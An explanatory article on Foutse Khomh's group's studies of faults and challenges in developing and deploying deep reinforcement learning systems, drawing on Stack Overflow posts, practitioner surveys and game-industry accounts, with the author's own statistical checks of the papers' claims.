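# Foutse Khomh's research on the challenges of developing and deploying deep reinforcement learning systems

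## The starting point: faults in deep reinforcement learning programs (2021–2022)

Foutse Khomh is a software engineering researcher at Polytechnique Montréal. Since 2021, his group has published studies on what goes wrong when people build and deploy deep reinforcement learning (DRL) systems. DRL trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, guided by rewards.

Khomh is a full professor and leads SWAT, a team that works on software analytics and cloud engineering. According to Polytechnique Montréal's *Directory of Experts*, he holds three research chairs: a Canada Research Chair on trustworthy intelligent software, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair on trustworthy machine learning software, and an FRQ-IVADO chair on quality assurance for machine learning applications. In January 2026 he began a four-year term as the school's director of research and innovation, which the Quebec AI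 institute Mila announced in *Professor Foutse Khomh Appointed Director of Research and Innovation at Polytechnique Montréal*. Each of the DRL papers has one of his students or colleagues as first author and Khomh as a co-author.

Researchers have applied DRL to robots, video games, healthcare, finance, driving and the steering of high-altitude balloons. These systems are difficult for software engineers because developers write a learning procedure rather than the final behaviour, which develops gradually during training. Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* that this gradual change in behaviour makes traditional quality assurance techniques inadequate.

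### How an agent learns, and why its faults are hard to see

A DRL program has two main parts. The agent observes, acts and learns. The environment is the real or simulated world in which the agent acts, together with the code that represents it. At each time step *t* the agent picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The environment then returns a reward *r<sub>t</sub>* and moves to a new state *s<sub>t+1</sub>*, which the agent observes in full or in part. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation is its policy, written π. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

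*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

CartPole is a standard beginner's problem, which TensorFlow's *Introduction to RL and Deep Q Networks* calls the "Hello, World!" of reinforcement learning. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent can push the cart left or right. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It earns a reward of 1 for every time step the pole stays upright. An episode, or one round of play, ends when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its permitted range.

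Many programs solve CartPole with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible action. The estimate for action *a* in state *s* is the Q-value, *Q(s,a)*. Two additions keep the training stable. A replay buffer stores past steps so that the network can train on random batches of them. A target network, a copy of the main network that the program updates only occasionally, provides steadier values to learn from. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it must also explore by trying other actions to learn about them. In the common epsilon-greedy method, the agent takes a random action with probability ε, which shrinks as training goes on.

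Several features of this loop make mistakes hard to notice. The agent's own actions produce its training data, so the data change as the agent learns, and an agent with a fault in its code may go on to collect poor data and train on them. In image classification, by contrast, the data exist before training starts and a developer can inspect them. DRL results also depend heavily on chance. A program generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, a guide from the AI company OpenAI, describes DRL as brittle with respect to the seed. Two groups of runs that differ only in their seeds can give learning curves so far apart that they seem to come from different methods, so a developer cannot tell from one bad run whether the cause is a fault in the code or an unlucky seed.

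Achiam writes that broken reinforcement learning code "almost always fails silently", meaning that it appears to work but the agent never learns the task. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021), the first of the group's DRL studies considered here, offers some support for this. It lists symptoms for 11 real programs with faults. Seven showed only poor performance, two showed unstable learning with a growing error, and only two stopped with an error message. The sample is small, and people may be more likely to ask for help when there is no error message to search for, but the pattern fits practitioners' advice.

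### The method that the studies share

When faults are hard to see in the code, researchers can look at where developers describe them. The group's main source is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each question is tagged by subject, and the person who asked it can mark one answer as accepted to show that it solved the problem. The researchers search by tag and keyword, remove duplicates and irrelevant posts, and read the rest, including the code and comments.

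The researchers then apply open coding, a qualitative research technique that starts without a fixed list of categories. A rater writes a short label for the problem in each post. The team merges similar labels into categories and groups these under broader ones, checking that each category is a kind of the broader one above it. The result is a tree of categories, called a taxonomy.

Two people may read the same post differently, so the later studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

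κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of posts on which the raters agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two raters agree on 80% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. In *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023) obtained 0.784 for posts that two raters labelled independently, excluding those that did not fit the existing categories. Morovati and colleagues obtained 86%, but they calculated it after finalising the labels, so their figure is weaker evidence of independent agreement. Nikanjam and colleagues reported no kappa. Two of them labelled every item, the others commented and proposed changes, and the team resolved conflicts in a meeting.

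In the last step, the researchers survey DRL practitioners who had no part in building the taxonomy. They describe each category and ask whether the practitioners have met the problem, how severe it was and how much effort it took. They end with an open question about anything missing from the taxonomy.

The studies also estimate how hard questions are from the share with no accepted answer and the time until an answer is accepted, usually given as a median. Haj Yahmed and colleagues define both measures, which are indirect. Nikanjam and colleagues found 2,072 posts, of which 1,743 (84%) had no accepted answer. They read a random sample of 207 of these 1,743 to find out why. In 32% of the sample, at least one reply was correct but the asker had never marked it as accepted. In another 2%, the askers had solved their own problem without marking the solution. If the sample is representative,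 about 56% of all the questions really lacked a good answer, rather than 84%. The rest of the sample included basic questions about concepts (20%), open-ended questions about how to implement something (27%) and irrelevant posts (7%).

Nikanjam and colleagues found that DRL questions took a median of about 13 hours and an average of 2.07 days to get an accepted answer. Earlier researchers had reported an average of under five hours for difficult questions about deep learning. Nikanjam and colleagues suggest that DRL questions take longer because DRL systems are more complex and fewer experts are around to answer. Waiting time cannot separate these two causes, so it is an imperfect measure of how difficult the technology itself is. Morovati and colleagues add that askers wrote 16% of the accepted answers in their data, usually after a very specific question had gone unanswered for a long time.

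### Twenty-seven faults in eleven types

A fault is a defect in a program that makes its behaviour differ from what was intended. To collect real ones, Nikanjam and colleagues chose four popular tools for DRL programming: OpenAI Gym, which provides standard environments, and Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce, which provide learning algorithms. They took Stack Overflow questions about these tools or about reinforcement learning in general, along with reports from the tools' issue trackers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Keeping only questions with an accepted answer left 329 posts. Keeping only closed issues left 432. The total was 761 artifacts. (By coincidence, the trackers had also held 761 issues before the filter.)

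The team kept very few of these after reading them. They dropped defects in the tool itself, ordinary programming mistakes, cases whose root cause they could not establish, and anything that did not concern fixing a bug. They found 47 reports of relevant problems, about 86% of them on Stack Overflow, and ended with 27 labelled faults. That is one for every 28 artifacts, or about two and a half for each of the 11 types. A sample of this size can show that a kind of fault occurs, but not how common it is compared with others.

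The filters probably also excluded the most obscure faults, because faults that nobody managed to solve left no accepted answer or closed issue. Nikanjam and colleagues observe that none of their faults fits the categories of an earlier taxonomy of deep learning faults by Humbatova and colleagues. This is partly because they set out to exclude faults that can arise in any neural network.

The 11 types fall into four groups, and the smallest mistakes concern interaction with the environment. A program has to step the environment, which means moving it to its next state and collecting the reward. It also has to detect when an episode ends, then reset or close the environment. In post 50308750, a developer's program played random moves in the video game Breakout and then failed with an error because the code never closed the environment. Failing to detect the end of an episode causes less obvious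 damage. In CartPole, a program that doesn't detect that the pole has fallen may keep counting future rewards that can no longer arrive, and so treat the fall as no worse than any other step.

The two types of exploration fault are missing exploration and an unsuitable exploration rate. For three of the 11 programs with listed symptoms, the recommended repair was to lower the exploration rate.

The largest group concerns updating the networks. A developer may use the wrong update formula, update the wrong network, miscalculate the gradients (the quantities that determine which way to adjust each weight), or refresh a network at the wrong intervals. In posts 57106676 and 56964657, learning was unstable and the error kept growing, and the recommended fix was to update the target network more frequently. But Nikanjam and colleagues warn that too high an update rate can also make learning unstable.

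The remaining group covers faults in the output layer, the network's last stage. Depending on the algorithm, this layer may have to produce a single action, a set of probabilities or a set of reward estimates, and each needs a different design. One real example of a fault is a sigmoid function on an output that should be a reward value. A sigmoid only produces numbers between 0 and 1. In CartPole, a state from which the pole will stay up for another 50 steps has a value close to 50 when γ is near 1, and a network that ends in a sigmoid can never learn to output that value.

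### A worked example: missing exploration

Post 47750291 shows that a small fault can be serious. A developer's DQN agent for CartPole ran, but its reward rose to a mediocre level and stayed there. The code had the expected network, replay buffer, training routine and loop over episodes. The fault was that the function for choosing actions always returned the one with the highest Q-value.

At the start of training, the Q-values are close to arbitrary because the network's weights are. If they happen to favour pushing left in most states, the agent pushes left, the replay buffer fills with left pushes, and the network is trained on little evidence about what pushing right would have achieved. The agent's choices change somewhat as the estimates shift during training, and developers sometimes rely on this for enough variety. Nikanjam and colleagues consider an explicit method such as epsilon-greedy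 more effective.

The accepted answer added a condition at the top of the function. With probability

ε = 2<sup>−episode/30</sup>

the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value as before. The probability is 1 in episode 0, when the estimates are worth nothing. It is 0.5 at episode 30, 0.25 at episode 60 and 0.125 at episode 90, and by episode 300 it is about 0.001. CartPole has only two actions, so half of the random choices coincide with what the network would have picked anyway. At episode 30 the agent departs from the network's choice in about a quarter of its steps.

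The number 30 in the formula is a value judged to suit this task. If it is much smaller, the agent stops exploring before its estimates are good, and if it is much larger, the agent keeps acting at random long after it could have done better. In both cases the developer has replaced one fault, missing exploration, with another, an unsuitable exploration rate, and again no error message appears.

### What practitioners reported

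To check the taxonomy, Nikanjam and colleagues wrote to 210 people, 170 found through GitHub and 40 through Stack Overflow. Eleven developers and 8 researchers replied, with a median of one to three years of DRL experience. The table gives the share of all 19 who had encountered each type of fault, and the share who called it both major and hard to fix.

| Group | Type of fault | Had met it | Major and hard to fix |
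|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | Missing step | 37% | 5% |
| | Missing terminal state | 58% | 5% |
| | Missing reset or close | 63% | 0% |
| Exploration | Missing exploration | 89% | 63% |
| | Unsuitable exploration rate | 89% | 42% |
| Updating networks | Wrong update rule | 89% | 32% |
| | Unsuitable update frequency | 84% | 37% |
| | Wrong network update | 84% | 37% |
| | Wrong calculation of gradients | 68% | 16% |
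| Output layer | Wrong output | 47% | 5% |
| | Wrong activation function | 58% | 0% |

Of the 19 respondents, 12 (63%) rated missing exploration as major and hard, even though repairing it can take two lines of code. The effort presumably goes into finding the fault, since most other faults on the list have the same symptom, a disappointing reward. At the other extreme, 53% rated forgetting to reset or close the environment as minor and easy.

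Each percentage point in the table represents less than a fifth of a respondent, so only the large gaps mean much. Only 9% of the people asked chose to answer, and they judged categories the researchers had given them. Nikanjam and colleagues acknowledge that this may have steered the replies. The survey is decent evidence that these faults occur outside the 27 cases, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

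The free comments were mostly about practical difficulties. Respondents complained that random seeds made it hard to reproduce a result or to judge whether an implementation was correct. One called finding a good seed "annoying" and its effect on performance "even worse". Others preferred to write everything from scratch because the DRL frameworks were so modular that the logic was spread over many files. One argued for algorithms that fit in a single file because they are easier to debug. Achiam likewise advises newcomers to write the shortest correct version of each algorithm themselves. However, developers who don't use a shared framework lose the benefit of code that other people have already tested. Some respondents also had difficulty scaling up experiments, for example to a reasonable number of agents in one environment.

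When asked what the taxonomy lacked, three people named the definition of the problem, including the choice of a reward function. Nikanjam and colleagues left this out because it is not directly a fault in the program. The same paper introduces DRLinter, a tool that searches code for the faults in the taxonomy, so it cannot detect a badly chosen reward when the code is correct. The final version appeared in the journal *Automated Software Engineering* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2022). In its next studies, the group broadened its research from faults to challenges, meaning any difficulty that a developer meets in completing a task.

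## What goes wrong in deployment: the 2023 taxonomy of 31 challenges

Deployment means moving a trained agent to the platform where it will work, such as a server, a phone or a game. At the International Conference on Software Maintenance and Evolution in October 2023, Haj Yahmed and colleagues presented a study of the challenges developers face when deploying DRL systems. Its design follows that of *A Comprehensive Study on Challenges in Deploying Deep Learning Based Software* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020). DRL adds some work because a deployed agent keeps exchanging observations and actions with its environment, whereas a deployed image classifier receives a picture and returns a label. Developers therefore also have to get the environment, and the connection to it, working on the new platform.

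### Posts and survey

Haj Yahmed and colleagues downloaded the Stack Overflow archive on 11 October 2022. They found 2,996 questions by searching for the tag "reinforcement-learning" and the tags of popular DRL frameworks. They then added questions about the general deep learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow that contained a DRL keyword, bringing the total to 3,659. Next, they searched for words such as "cloud", "embedded system" and "browser" and for the tags of specific products, and read the results to remove duplicates and irrelevant questions. This left 357 posts: 152 about servers and cloud services, 91 about game engines (software for building video games, such as Unity), 69 about mobile and embedded devices, and 45 about browsers.

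Two researchers drafted the taxonomy from 40% of the posts and labelled the rest independently. A third researcher, with more than ten years of experience, settled their disagreements.

The team also sent a survey to 218 people and received 21 replies, from 13 researchers and 8 practitioners. Fifteen of the replies came from 207 people found through GitHub and Stack Overflow. The other six came from 11 personal contacts, who may have judged the taxonomy more favorably because they knew someone on the team.

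### The eleven categories

The taxonomy has 31 challenges in 11 categories. In the table, the columns on accepted answers and waiting times describe the Stack Overflow questions, and the last two columns describe the survey. The final column counts only respondents who had encountered the problem. The survey did not cover general questions.

| Category | Share of posts | No accepted answer | Median wait (hours) | Respondents who had met it | Of these, rated effort high |
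|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment infrastructure | 21.3% | 78% | 37.6 | 48% | 30% |
| General questions | 20.2% | 78% | 3 | – | – |
| RL environment | 14.0% | 76% | 32.9 | 81% | 41% |
| Data processing | 11.8% | 67% | 14.2 | 76% | 19% |
| Agent loading and saving | 11.1% | 58% | 76 | 71% | 20% |
| Performance | 6.2% | 68% | 50 | 67% | 36% |
| Communication | 5.9% | 81% | 98 | 24% | 0% |
| Environment rendering | 5.6% | 90% | 244.4 | 52% | 18% |
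| Agent export | 2.5% | 78% | 10.4 | 19% | 50% |
| Continuous learning | 0.8% | 67% | 6.8 | 19% | 50% |
| Request handling | 0.6% | 100% | – | 24% | 20% |

Deployment infrastructure is the software around the agent. Developers had trouble installing libraries, setting paths and configuration files, and managing memory. In one post, a developer reported that TensorFlow 1.7.0 did not work with their version of ML-Agents, Unity's toolkit for training agents. The RL environment category covers much the same problems in the code that represents the agent's world. One developer, for example, could not install the package for Atari games on a company server because of a compiler error.

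The boundary between these two categories is unclear. Haj Yahmed and colleagues classify a failure of OpenAI Gym inside a Docker container (a package that holds a program and its libraries) as an infrastructure problem. But Gym supplies the environment, and the error came from a graphics library, so other raters might have chosen RL environment or environment rendering. The order of the categories depends partly on such choices.

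Across all categories, the challenges that concern installing, configuring or matching versions of software account for 33.6% of all posts. This sum is not in the paper, but it suggests that much of the trouble in deploying DRL is routine software work, made worse by the number of parts that have to fit together.

General questions include conceptual questions (12.3% of all posts), questions about the whole process (5.6%) and questions about the limitations of a platform or framework (2.2%). One developer asked how to put a DRL network on a website. Another reported that an ML-Agents example returned no rewards, and an engineer apologised for the inconsistent documentation and later corrected it. Some posts seem only loosely related to deployment. In the paper's example of a conceptual question, from 2012, someone asked for the easiest 2D game library for the programming language Scala.

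### Moving the agent to another platform

Developers often train an agent in one framework and run it in another. Most data processing questions arise when the input has the wrong size or shape for the network, as when a developer ran a model trained with ML-Agents in TensorFlow. One question about loading and saving came from a developer who couldn't recover a trained network because of a wrong setting in Amazon's SageMaker service.

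Phones and embedded devices need a further step because they have little memory and computing power. Developers convert the network to a format the device supports, and often shrink it by quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers. Haj Yahmed and colleagues argue that quantization is riskier in DRL than in other deep learning because a small error can change the agent's action, which changes the next state and every later decision. About nine of the mobile and embedded posts (13%) concern agent export, and only two of those concern quantization.

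Stable Baselines3, a popular DRL framework, has no export tools of its own, and its documentation page *Exporting models* shows how many conversions deployment can take. To run an agent on Google's Coral, a small low-power chip, a developer has to convert it from PyTorch to ONNX, a common exchange format, then to TensorFlow, then to TensorFlow Lite, and finally to the chip's own format.

The same page warns that an exported network can leave out the last step of the original program, which converts the network's output to the correct range. The network may produce a number *a* between −1 and 1, which the program then has to rescale:

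action = low + 0.5 × (*a* + 1) × (high − low)

If a robot can steer between −30 and 30 degrees and the network outputs 0.5, the correct action is 15 degrees. Without the rescaling, the robot steers by half a degree, and no error message appears, as with most of the training faults described earlier.

### Servers without a display, slow machines and lost connections

Environment rendering means drawing the agent's world as images. It causes problems on servers because many environments expect a display, which servers often lack. Developers asked how to configure graphics libraries so that Gym would run on such machines. Only about 20 posts fall into this category, but they averaged 8,039 views, far more than posts in any other category.

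Performance questions are about speed and hardware use. One developer ran many simulated environments in parallel on a Google cloud service and found it half as fast as the development machine. Another found a Coral device significantly slower than an ordinary processor. Communication questions are about how to connect components, such as a game written in C++ and a learning algorithm written in Python.

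The two smallest categories contain two or three posts each. Request handling covers programs that send requests to a model on a server. Continuous learning covers agents that keep learning after deployment. One developer, for example, wanted a trained bot to keep adapting so that it would imitate a real player.

The categories RL environment, communication and environment rendering have no direct counterpart in the taxonomy of Chen and colleagues. Together they account for about a quarter of the DRL posts. Most of the other categories also occur in ordinary deep learning, where developers struggle to convert models, prepare data and install software.

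### Are deployment questions harder?

Haj Yahmed and colleagues conclude that deployment is harder than other DRL work. They found no accepted answer for 74% of the deployment questions, against 68% in a random sample of 339 other DRL questions. They did not report a significance test for this gap. A standard two-proportion test, using 71.1% as the share for both groups together, gives

*z* = (0.74 − 0.68) / √(0.711 × 0.289 × (1/357 + 1/339)) ≈ 1.75

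and a p-value of about 0.08. If the two kinds of question were equally likely to lack an accepted answer, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 8% of such samples. Researchers usually ask for less than 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a fairly large one.

The share of questions without an accepted answer also varied by platform, from 78% for both servers and browsers and 75% for mobile and embedded devices to 66% for game engines, slightly below the comparison group. Servers alone would pass the 5% significance threshold, with a p-value of about 0.02, but choosing a platform after seeing the results raises the chance of finding a gap by luck.

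Waiting times also support the conclusion. The median wait for an accepted answer was 22.58 hours for deployment questions and 8.83 hours for the others. A table in the same paper lists 20.6 hours for deployment, which changes little. These medians cover only questions with an accepted answer, roughly 93 about deployment and 108 others. Browser questions are again an exception, with a median of 3.1 hours.

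Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their earlier deep learning study, which had far more data. They compared 3,023 deployment questions with more than 67,000 others. Of the deployment questions, 70.7% had no accepted answer, compared with 62.7% of the others, and a proportion test confirmed the difference. Median waits were 404.9 and 145.8 minutes, a ratio of 2.8, close to the 2.6 for DRL. DRL deployment questions are therefore probably harder to get answered, although the 74% and 68% alone do not establish this. As with DRL questions in general, the cause may be a shortage of experts rather than harder work.

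### Is communication the hardest category?

Haj Yahmed and colleagues call communication the most difficult of the categories common to all platforms, because it has the highest share of questions without an accepted answer (81%) and the longest median wait for one (98 hours). The percentages in their tables imply that the category contains only about 21 posts, with eleven for game engines, seven for servers, two for browsers and one for mobile devices. The 98-hour median is based on the four posts that have an accepted answer. One more accepted answer would have lowered the 81% to 76%, below the shares for general questions and infrastructure.

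The survey does not support the ranking either. About five of the 21 respondents had met communication problems. Four of them rated the effort as medium, one as low and none as high. About 17 respondents had met problems with the RL environment. Eleven of them called these problems highly severe, and seven said they took a lot of effort. On this evidence, the RL environment is a stronger candidate for the main difficulty, since it is both common and troublesome in both the posts and the survey.

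Haj Yahmed and colleagues also report that difficult challenges tend to be popular. They found a rank correlation of 0.47 (p = 0.011) between the average score of posts and the median wait for an answer. Some of these medians are based on almost no data. For infrastructure on mobile devices, the median of 0.1 hours appears to come from a single accepted answer. Age could also explain part of the correlation, because older questions have had more time to collect both votes and late answers.

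### What the respondents found missing

Three survey respondents named difficulties missing from the taxonomy. One described the gap between the training environment and the real one. An agent may exploit details of the simulator that differ from the real environment, and then perform badly after deployment. Another named partial observability and changing conditions. A recommendation system, for instance, must adapt as its users' behaviour changes. Khomh's group later addressed this problem with a repair tool called Dr. DRL. The third found it hard to explain DRL-specific problems to colleagues who knew little about machine learning.

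The first two are prominent in an earlier list by researchers at Google and DeepMind. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, describe nine difficulties in using reinforcement learning outside simulations:

1. The agent may have to learn from fixed records of how an earlier controller behaved.
2. It may have to learn on the real system, from little data.
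3. The possible states and actions can be continuous and very numerous.
4. The agent must rarely or never break safety constraints.
5. It cannot observe everything that matters, and the system changes over time.
6. The owners may not know exactly what they want to optimise, or may want several things at once.
7. Operators want explanations of what the agent does.
8. The agent has to decide as fast as the system requires.
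9. Sensors, controls or rewards may respond with a delay.

Only a few of these have a clear match among the 11 categories. The performance category overlaps with the need for fast decisions, and the continuous learning category overlaps with changing systems. Safety, unclear goals and explanations have no category.

One reason is that the two groups of researchers mean different things by deployment. Haj Yahmed and colleagues study the transfer of an agent that has finished its main training. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mostly consider systems for which nobody has a good simulator, so the agent has to learn while it operates. Exploration is then a safety problem. They express it as finding the policy π with the highest total reward *R*(π), subject to

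*C<sub>k</sub>*(π) ≤ *V<sub>k</sub>* for every constraint *k*

where *C<sub>k</sub>* is a cumulative cost, such as time spent above a safe temperature, and *V<sub>k</sub>* is the most that the operator will accept. Old records give the agent little help with this, because the previous controller will rarely have broken the constraints. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations of each constraint separately, since a good average reward can hide them.

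The taxonomy describes what developers ask for help with, so the absence of safety from it is not evidence that safety is a minor concern. Rare accidents and disagreements about what a company wants are much harder to post on Stack Overflow than installation errors. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) provides test environments in which researchers can measure how such difficulties affect an algorithm.

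More recent work describes similar problems. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that one real deployment had problems with partial observability, delayed rewards, the weighting of different goals and dependence on a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical methods, treats deployment as a repeated cycle, because changes in the setting can force developers to redesign the system and deploy it again.

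### Two accounts from a game company

Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) at the video game company Electronic Arts describe in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* how they added DRL to a system of scripted bots that test games before release. They estimate that checking 601 features of *Battlefield V* by hand would take about 300 years of work. The scripted bots had trouble with the helicopters in *Battlefield 2042*, which even experts found hard to fly and whose flight settings kept changing during development. They also had trouble with zero-gravity movement in *Dead Space*.

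The team first tested rewards and observations in a simple prototype, then trained the agent in a stripped-down version of the game, and finally put it into the full game. For *Battlefield 2042*, they could train 250 agents at once on five servers. For *Dead Space*, a single-player game, they managed only seven. When they tried to save time by running the helicopter game faster than normal, parked helicopters fell through the ground.

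The trained network was then added to the game's files in ONNX format so it could run without the training system. The game collected the agent's observations with the same code as in training, which removes one possible source of the mismatched inputs described on Stack Overflow. The testing system allowed less than 100 microseconds for each decision, so the networks had to be small.

This account includes several challenges from the taxonomy, among them communication, export and performance, but the most persistent problem was that the game kept changing. Gillberg and colleagues advise starting from a stable copy of the game and accepting updates only once training works. They also advise testing the training setup continuously, because developers will almost certainly have to retrain the agent. They recommend keeping scripted bots for tasks they do well and using DRL only where it is needed.

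Three years later the company reported on agents that play alongside customers, which must meet stricter demands. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) trained a goalkeeper for the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*. The goalkeeper had to make each decision within 200 microseconds, and it took 170 on the slowest hardware they tested. They also cut training from as much as four days to about 12 hours, so a developer could start training in the evening and have a new agent the next day. The new goalkeeper saved 10% more shots than the hand-coded one, and playtesters found it more believable.

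If players discover a weakness after release, the developers can correct the agent with two to four hours of further training, but each correction increases the risk that the agent forgets earlier skills. Sestini and colleagues also say that developers still lack systematic ways to check an agent's behaviour before release. Both accounts come from one large company with its own research staff. A smaller team might get stuck much earlier, on the installation problems that are common in the Stack Overflow data.

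### Advice and its limits

Haj Yahmed and colleagues suggest that developers use the taxonomy as a checklist of skills to acquire before deploying a DRL system, and that managers set aside more time for the parts specific to DRL. They ask researchers for tools that configure systems automatically, rules that detect wrong settings, and ways to monitor a deployment and warn developers of problems. Their data best support the request for configuration tools, since a third of the posts concern installation, configuration or versions. Only about 1% of the posts are about monitoring, so the case for it depends more on other literature.

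The researchers acknowledge three limits to the advice. They may have missed relevant posts because of the tags and keywords they chose, they relied on a single website, and they labelled posts by hand, which is subjective. They planned to interview practitioners and use more sources in later work.

The researchers want framework developers to provide better documentation and tools that cover the whole path from training to deployment, because most existing tools of this kind support DRL poorly or not at all. Some of this work is unfinished. Ray's *External environments and applications*, part of the documentation for the DRL library RLlib, describes a protocol for connecting an agent to an outside game or simulator. It includes a CartPole example, but the developers still call support for external applications "a work in progress" and have not finished the adapters for popular game engines.

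## What developers struggle with while building: the 2023–2024 study

Morovati and colleagues studied the stage before deployment, when developers design, program and train an agent. They posted a first version of their paper in October 2023 and published the final one in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* in June 2024. They relied mainly on Stack Overflow questions and a survey of 65 practitioners. About half of the questions concerned basic concepts or the use of DRL libraries, whereas the practitioners most often reported trouble with rewards and environments.

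### Challenges and faults

Nikanjam and colleagues had looked only for faults. According to Morovati and colleagues, they therefore set aside 305 of their 329 Stack Overflow posts. But a developer can be stuck without having written any faulty code. One person who wanted to build a football game with deep Q-learning could not work out what the symbol Φ meant in the published algorithm. (It stands for the step that turns raw screen images into the network's input.)

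Morovati and colleagues study challenges, a broader category than faults. Challenges may come from technical complexity, limited resources or a lack of expertise. None of the 253 posts in their largest group reports a fault. The study also covers the choice of a reward, which the fault taxonomy left out.

### From 3,083 posts to 870

The researchers started with posts tagged both "deep-learning" and "reinforcement-learning". They noted the other tags on those posts, added relevant ones such as "dqn", and repeated the search until no new tags appeared. Together with keyword searches, this produced 3,083 posts. They kept only the 927 with an accepted answer, because they could not tell whether replies to the other posts were correct.

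Four raters with experience of DRL development labelled the posts in ten rounds, with two raters for each post. They disagreed on 87 posts (9%) and removed 57 that were irrelevant or too general, which left 870. Of the 22 categories they created, 15 came from the first 100 posts and only one from the last five rounds, so more posts of the same kind would probably have added few new categories.

The search also found questions about older forms of reinforcement learning that don't use neural networks. One developer's program played noughts and crosses on a 3×3 board but ran out of memory on a 4×4 board, because it stored a Q-value for every position and action. Each square can be empty or hold one of two symbols, so there are at most 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 positions on the small board and 3<sup>16</sup>, or about 43 million, on the large one. With 16 possible moves, the table could need almost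 700 million entries. The accepted answer suggested using the board's symmetries to reduce this number.

Q-learning, which uses such a table, accounts for 28% of the questions about particular algorithms, compared with 15.3% for DQN. Some of the challenges in the study therefore apply to reinforcement learning in general.

### What the questions are about

The researchers counted a post under two categories if it asked two different questions, which brings the total to 885. The table shows the five main categories, with some counts calculated from percentages in the paper.

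| Category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DRL issues | 433 | 48.9% |
| DRL libraries and frameworks | 200 | 22.6% |
| General programming | 126 | 14.2% |
| Deep learning issues | 114 | 12.9% |
| Parallel processing | 12 | 1.4% |

The categories contain 21 specific challenges. The most common is comprehension, with 28.6% of all posts. These askers wanted help understanding, for example, a formula or the difference between two algorithms. Another 11.2% of posts concern problem design, or how to turn a task such as mini-golf into a DRL problem. The raters tried to divide this group further but could not, because most askers wanted broad advice on their own project.

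Other DRL issues concern one part of the program. A developer working on the game *Flappy Bird* had only the pixels on the screen and did not know how to detect from them whether the bird had scored or died, which the reward depended on. Another developer's error kept growing because the discount factor γ was 1. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, its discounted total can never exceed

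1 / (1 − γ)

which is 100 when γ is 0.99. With γ = 1 there is no upper limit in a task that never ends, so the values that the network has to learn can keep rising.

API usage, or how to call a library's functions, makes up 14.8% of posts. One developer who had trained an agent with RLlib could not find the network's weights. Other questions came from missing arguments or from functions that a newer version had changed or removed. Morovati and colleagues contrast the 14.8% with 5.3% in the deep learning taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues. But that taxonomy counts faults rather than questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

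The few questions about parallel processing mostly concern speed. One developer found that a DQN used less than 25% of the graphics processor, compared with about 70% for an image network. Another had trained a football agent for 40,000 episodes over six days and hoped that four threads, each running 10,000 episodes, would finish in a day and a half. But an agent's later episodes depend on what it learned in earlier ones, so four separate runs would produce four partly trained agents unless the agents shared what they learned.

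### The survey points to different problems

Morovati and colleagues collected the email addresses of 2,531 people who had contributed to DRL projects on GitHub and received 65 survey responses. Of the respondents, 55% were researchers and 46% had more than three years of DRL experience.

| Challenge | Share of posts | Respondents who had faced it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | at most 7.6% | 86% |
| Environment | 1.6% | 83% |
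| Hyperparameters | at most 7.6% | 80% |
| Problem design | 11.2% | 75% |
| Comprehension | 28.6% | 48% |
| API usage | 14.8% | 38% |

Hyperparameters, such as γ, are settings the developer chooses before training. The 7.6% is an upper limit because the 67 posts cover three other challenges as well as rewards and hyperparameters.

Reward and problem design differ by only about seven respondents, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The gap between these four and comprehension is much larger. The top four also took more work. Of the respondents who had faced problems with rewards, 44% rated the effort as high, compared with 8% for API usage.

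Morovati and colleagues attribute the contrast to the respondents' experience. At least 84% had worked with DRL for a year or more, and people who have mastered the basics no longer need to ask about them. They struggle when they try to solve a new problem.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The survey asked whether people had faced a challenge, and experienced developers were once beginners. If comprehension is a common early problem, many of them should have answered yes, unless they had forgotten or were thinking only of recent work. The paper does not report a comparison of new and experienced respondents, which would be a more direct test, though the new group would have had only about ten people.

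The askers' level of experience could also explain why so few posts concern the environment. Beginners often practise on ready-made problems such as CartPole, which come with an environment and a reward. A developer with a new task, such as controlling a machine in a factory, may have to write both. This is a guess, because the posts do not include the askers' level of experience.

The way the raters sorted the posts probably matters more. They put problems with installing or using Gym under libraries, although Gym supplies environments. The tag "openai-gym" appears on 59% of the library posts, or about 118, while the environment category has only 14 posts. If all 118 belonged under environments, that category's share would rise from 1.6% to 14.9%. This upper limit is close to the 14.0% for the RL environment category in the deployment study by Haj Yahmed and colleagues, who counted installation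 problems in that category. The raters also put theoretical questions about how to define a reward under comprehension rather than reward.

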